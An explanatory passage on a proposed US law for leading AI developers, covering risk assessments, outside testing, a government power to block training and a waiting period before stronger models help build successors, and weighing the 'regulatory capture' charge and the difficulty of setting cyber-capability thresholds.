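Amodei's November essay proposed a US law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He had also accused Anthropic of this in October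 2025.

The charge has some merit because compliance costs weigh more on smaller companies. If assessments and outside tests cost $50 million a year, a company with $200 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of it on them, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, would take in that amount in about seven hours. Limiting the law to the largest developers would avoid much of this problem. The power to block training would also first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, which had just lost two products to a government order. Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends mostly on which companies it covers and who carries out the tests.

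Such a law would still need a threshold for dangerous cyber ability. If Congress based the threshold on finding software flaws, the law would cover nearly every good coding model. A threshold based on complete exploits or attacks on defended networks would be narrower, but testers would have to replace their tests as often as they did in 2026. Regulators would also have to decide how much credit to give a developer's safeguards, which was the main disagreement in June. A statute could at least require officials to put their evidence in writing and give the company time to respond before it had to withdraw a model.
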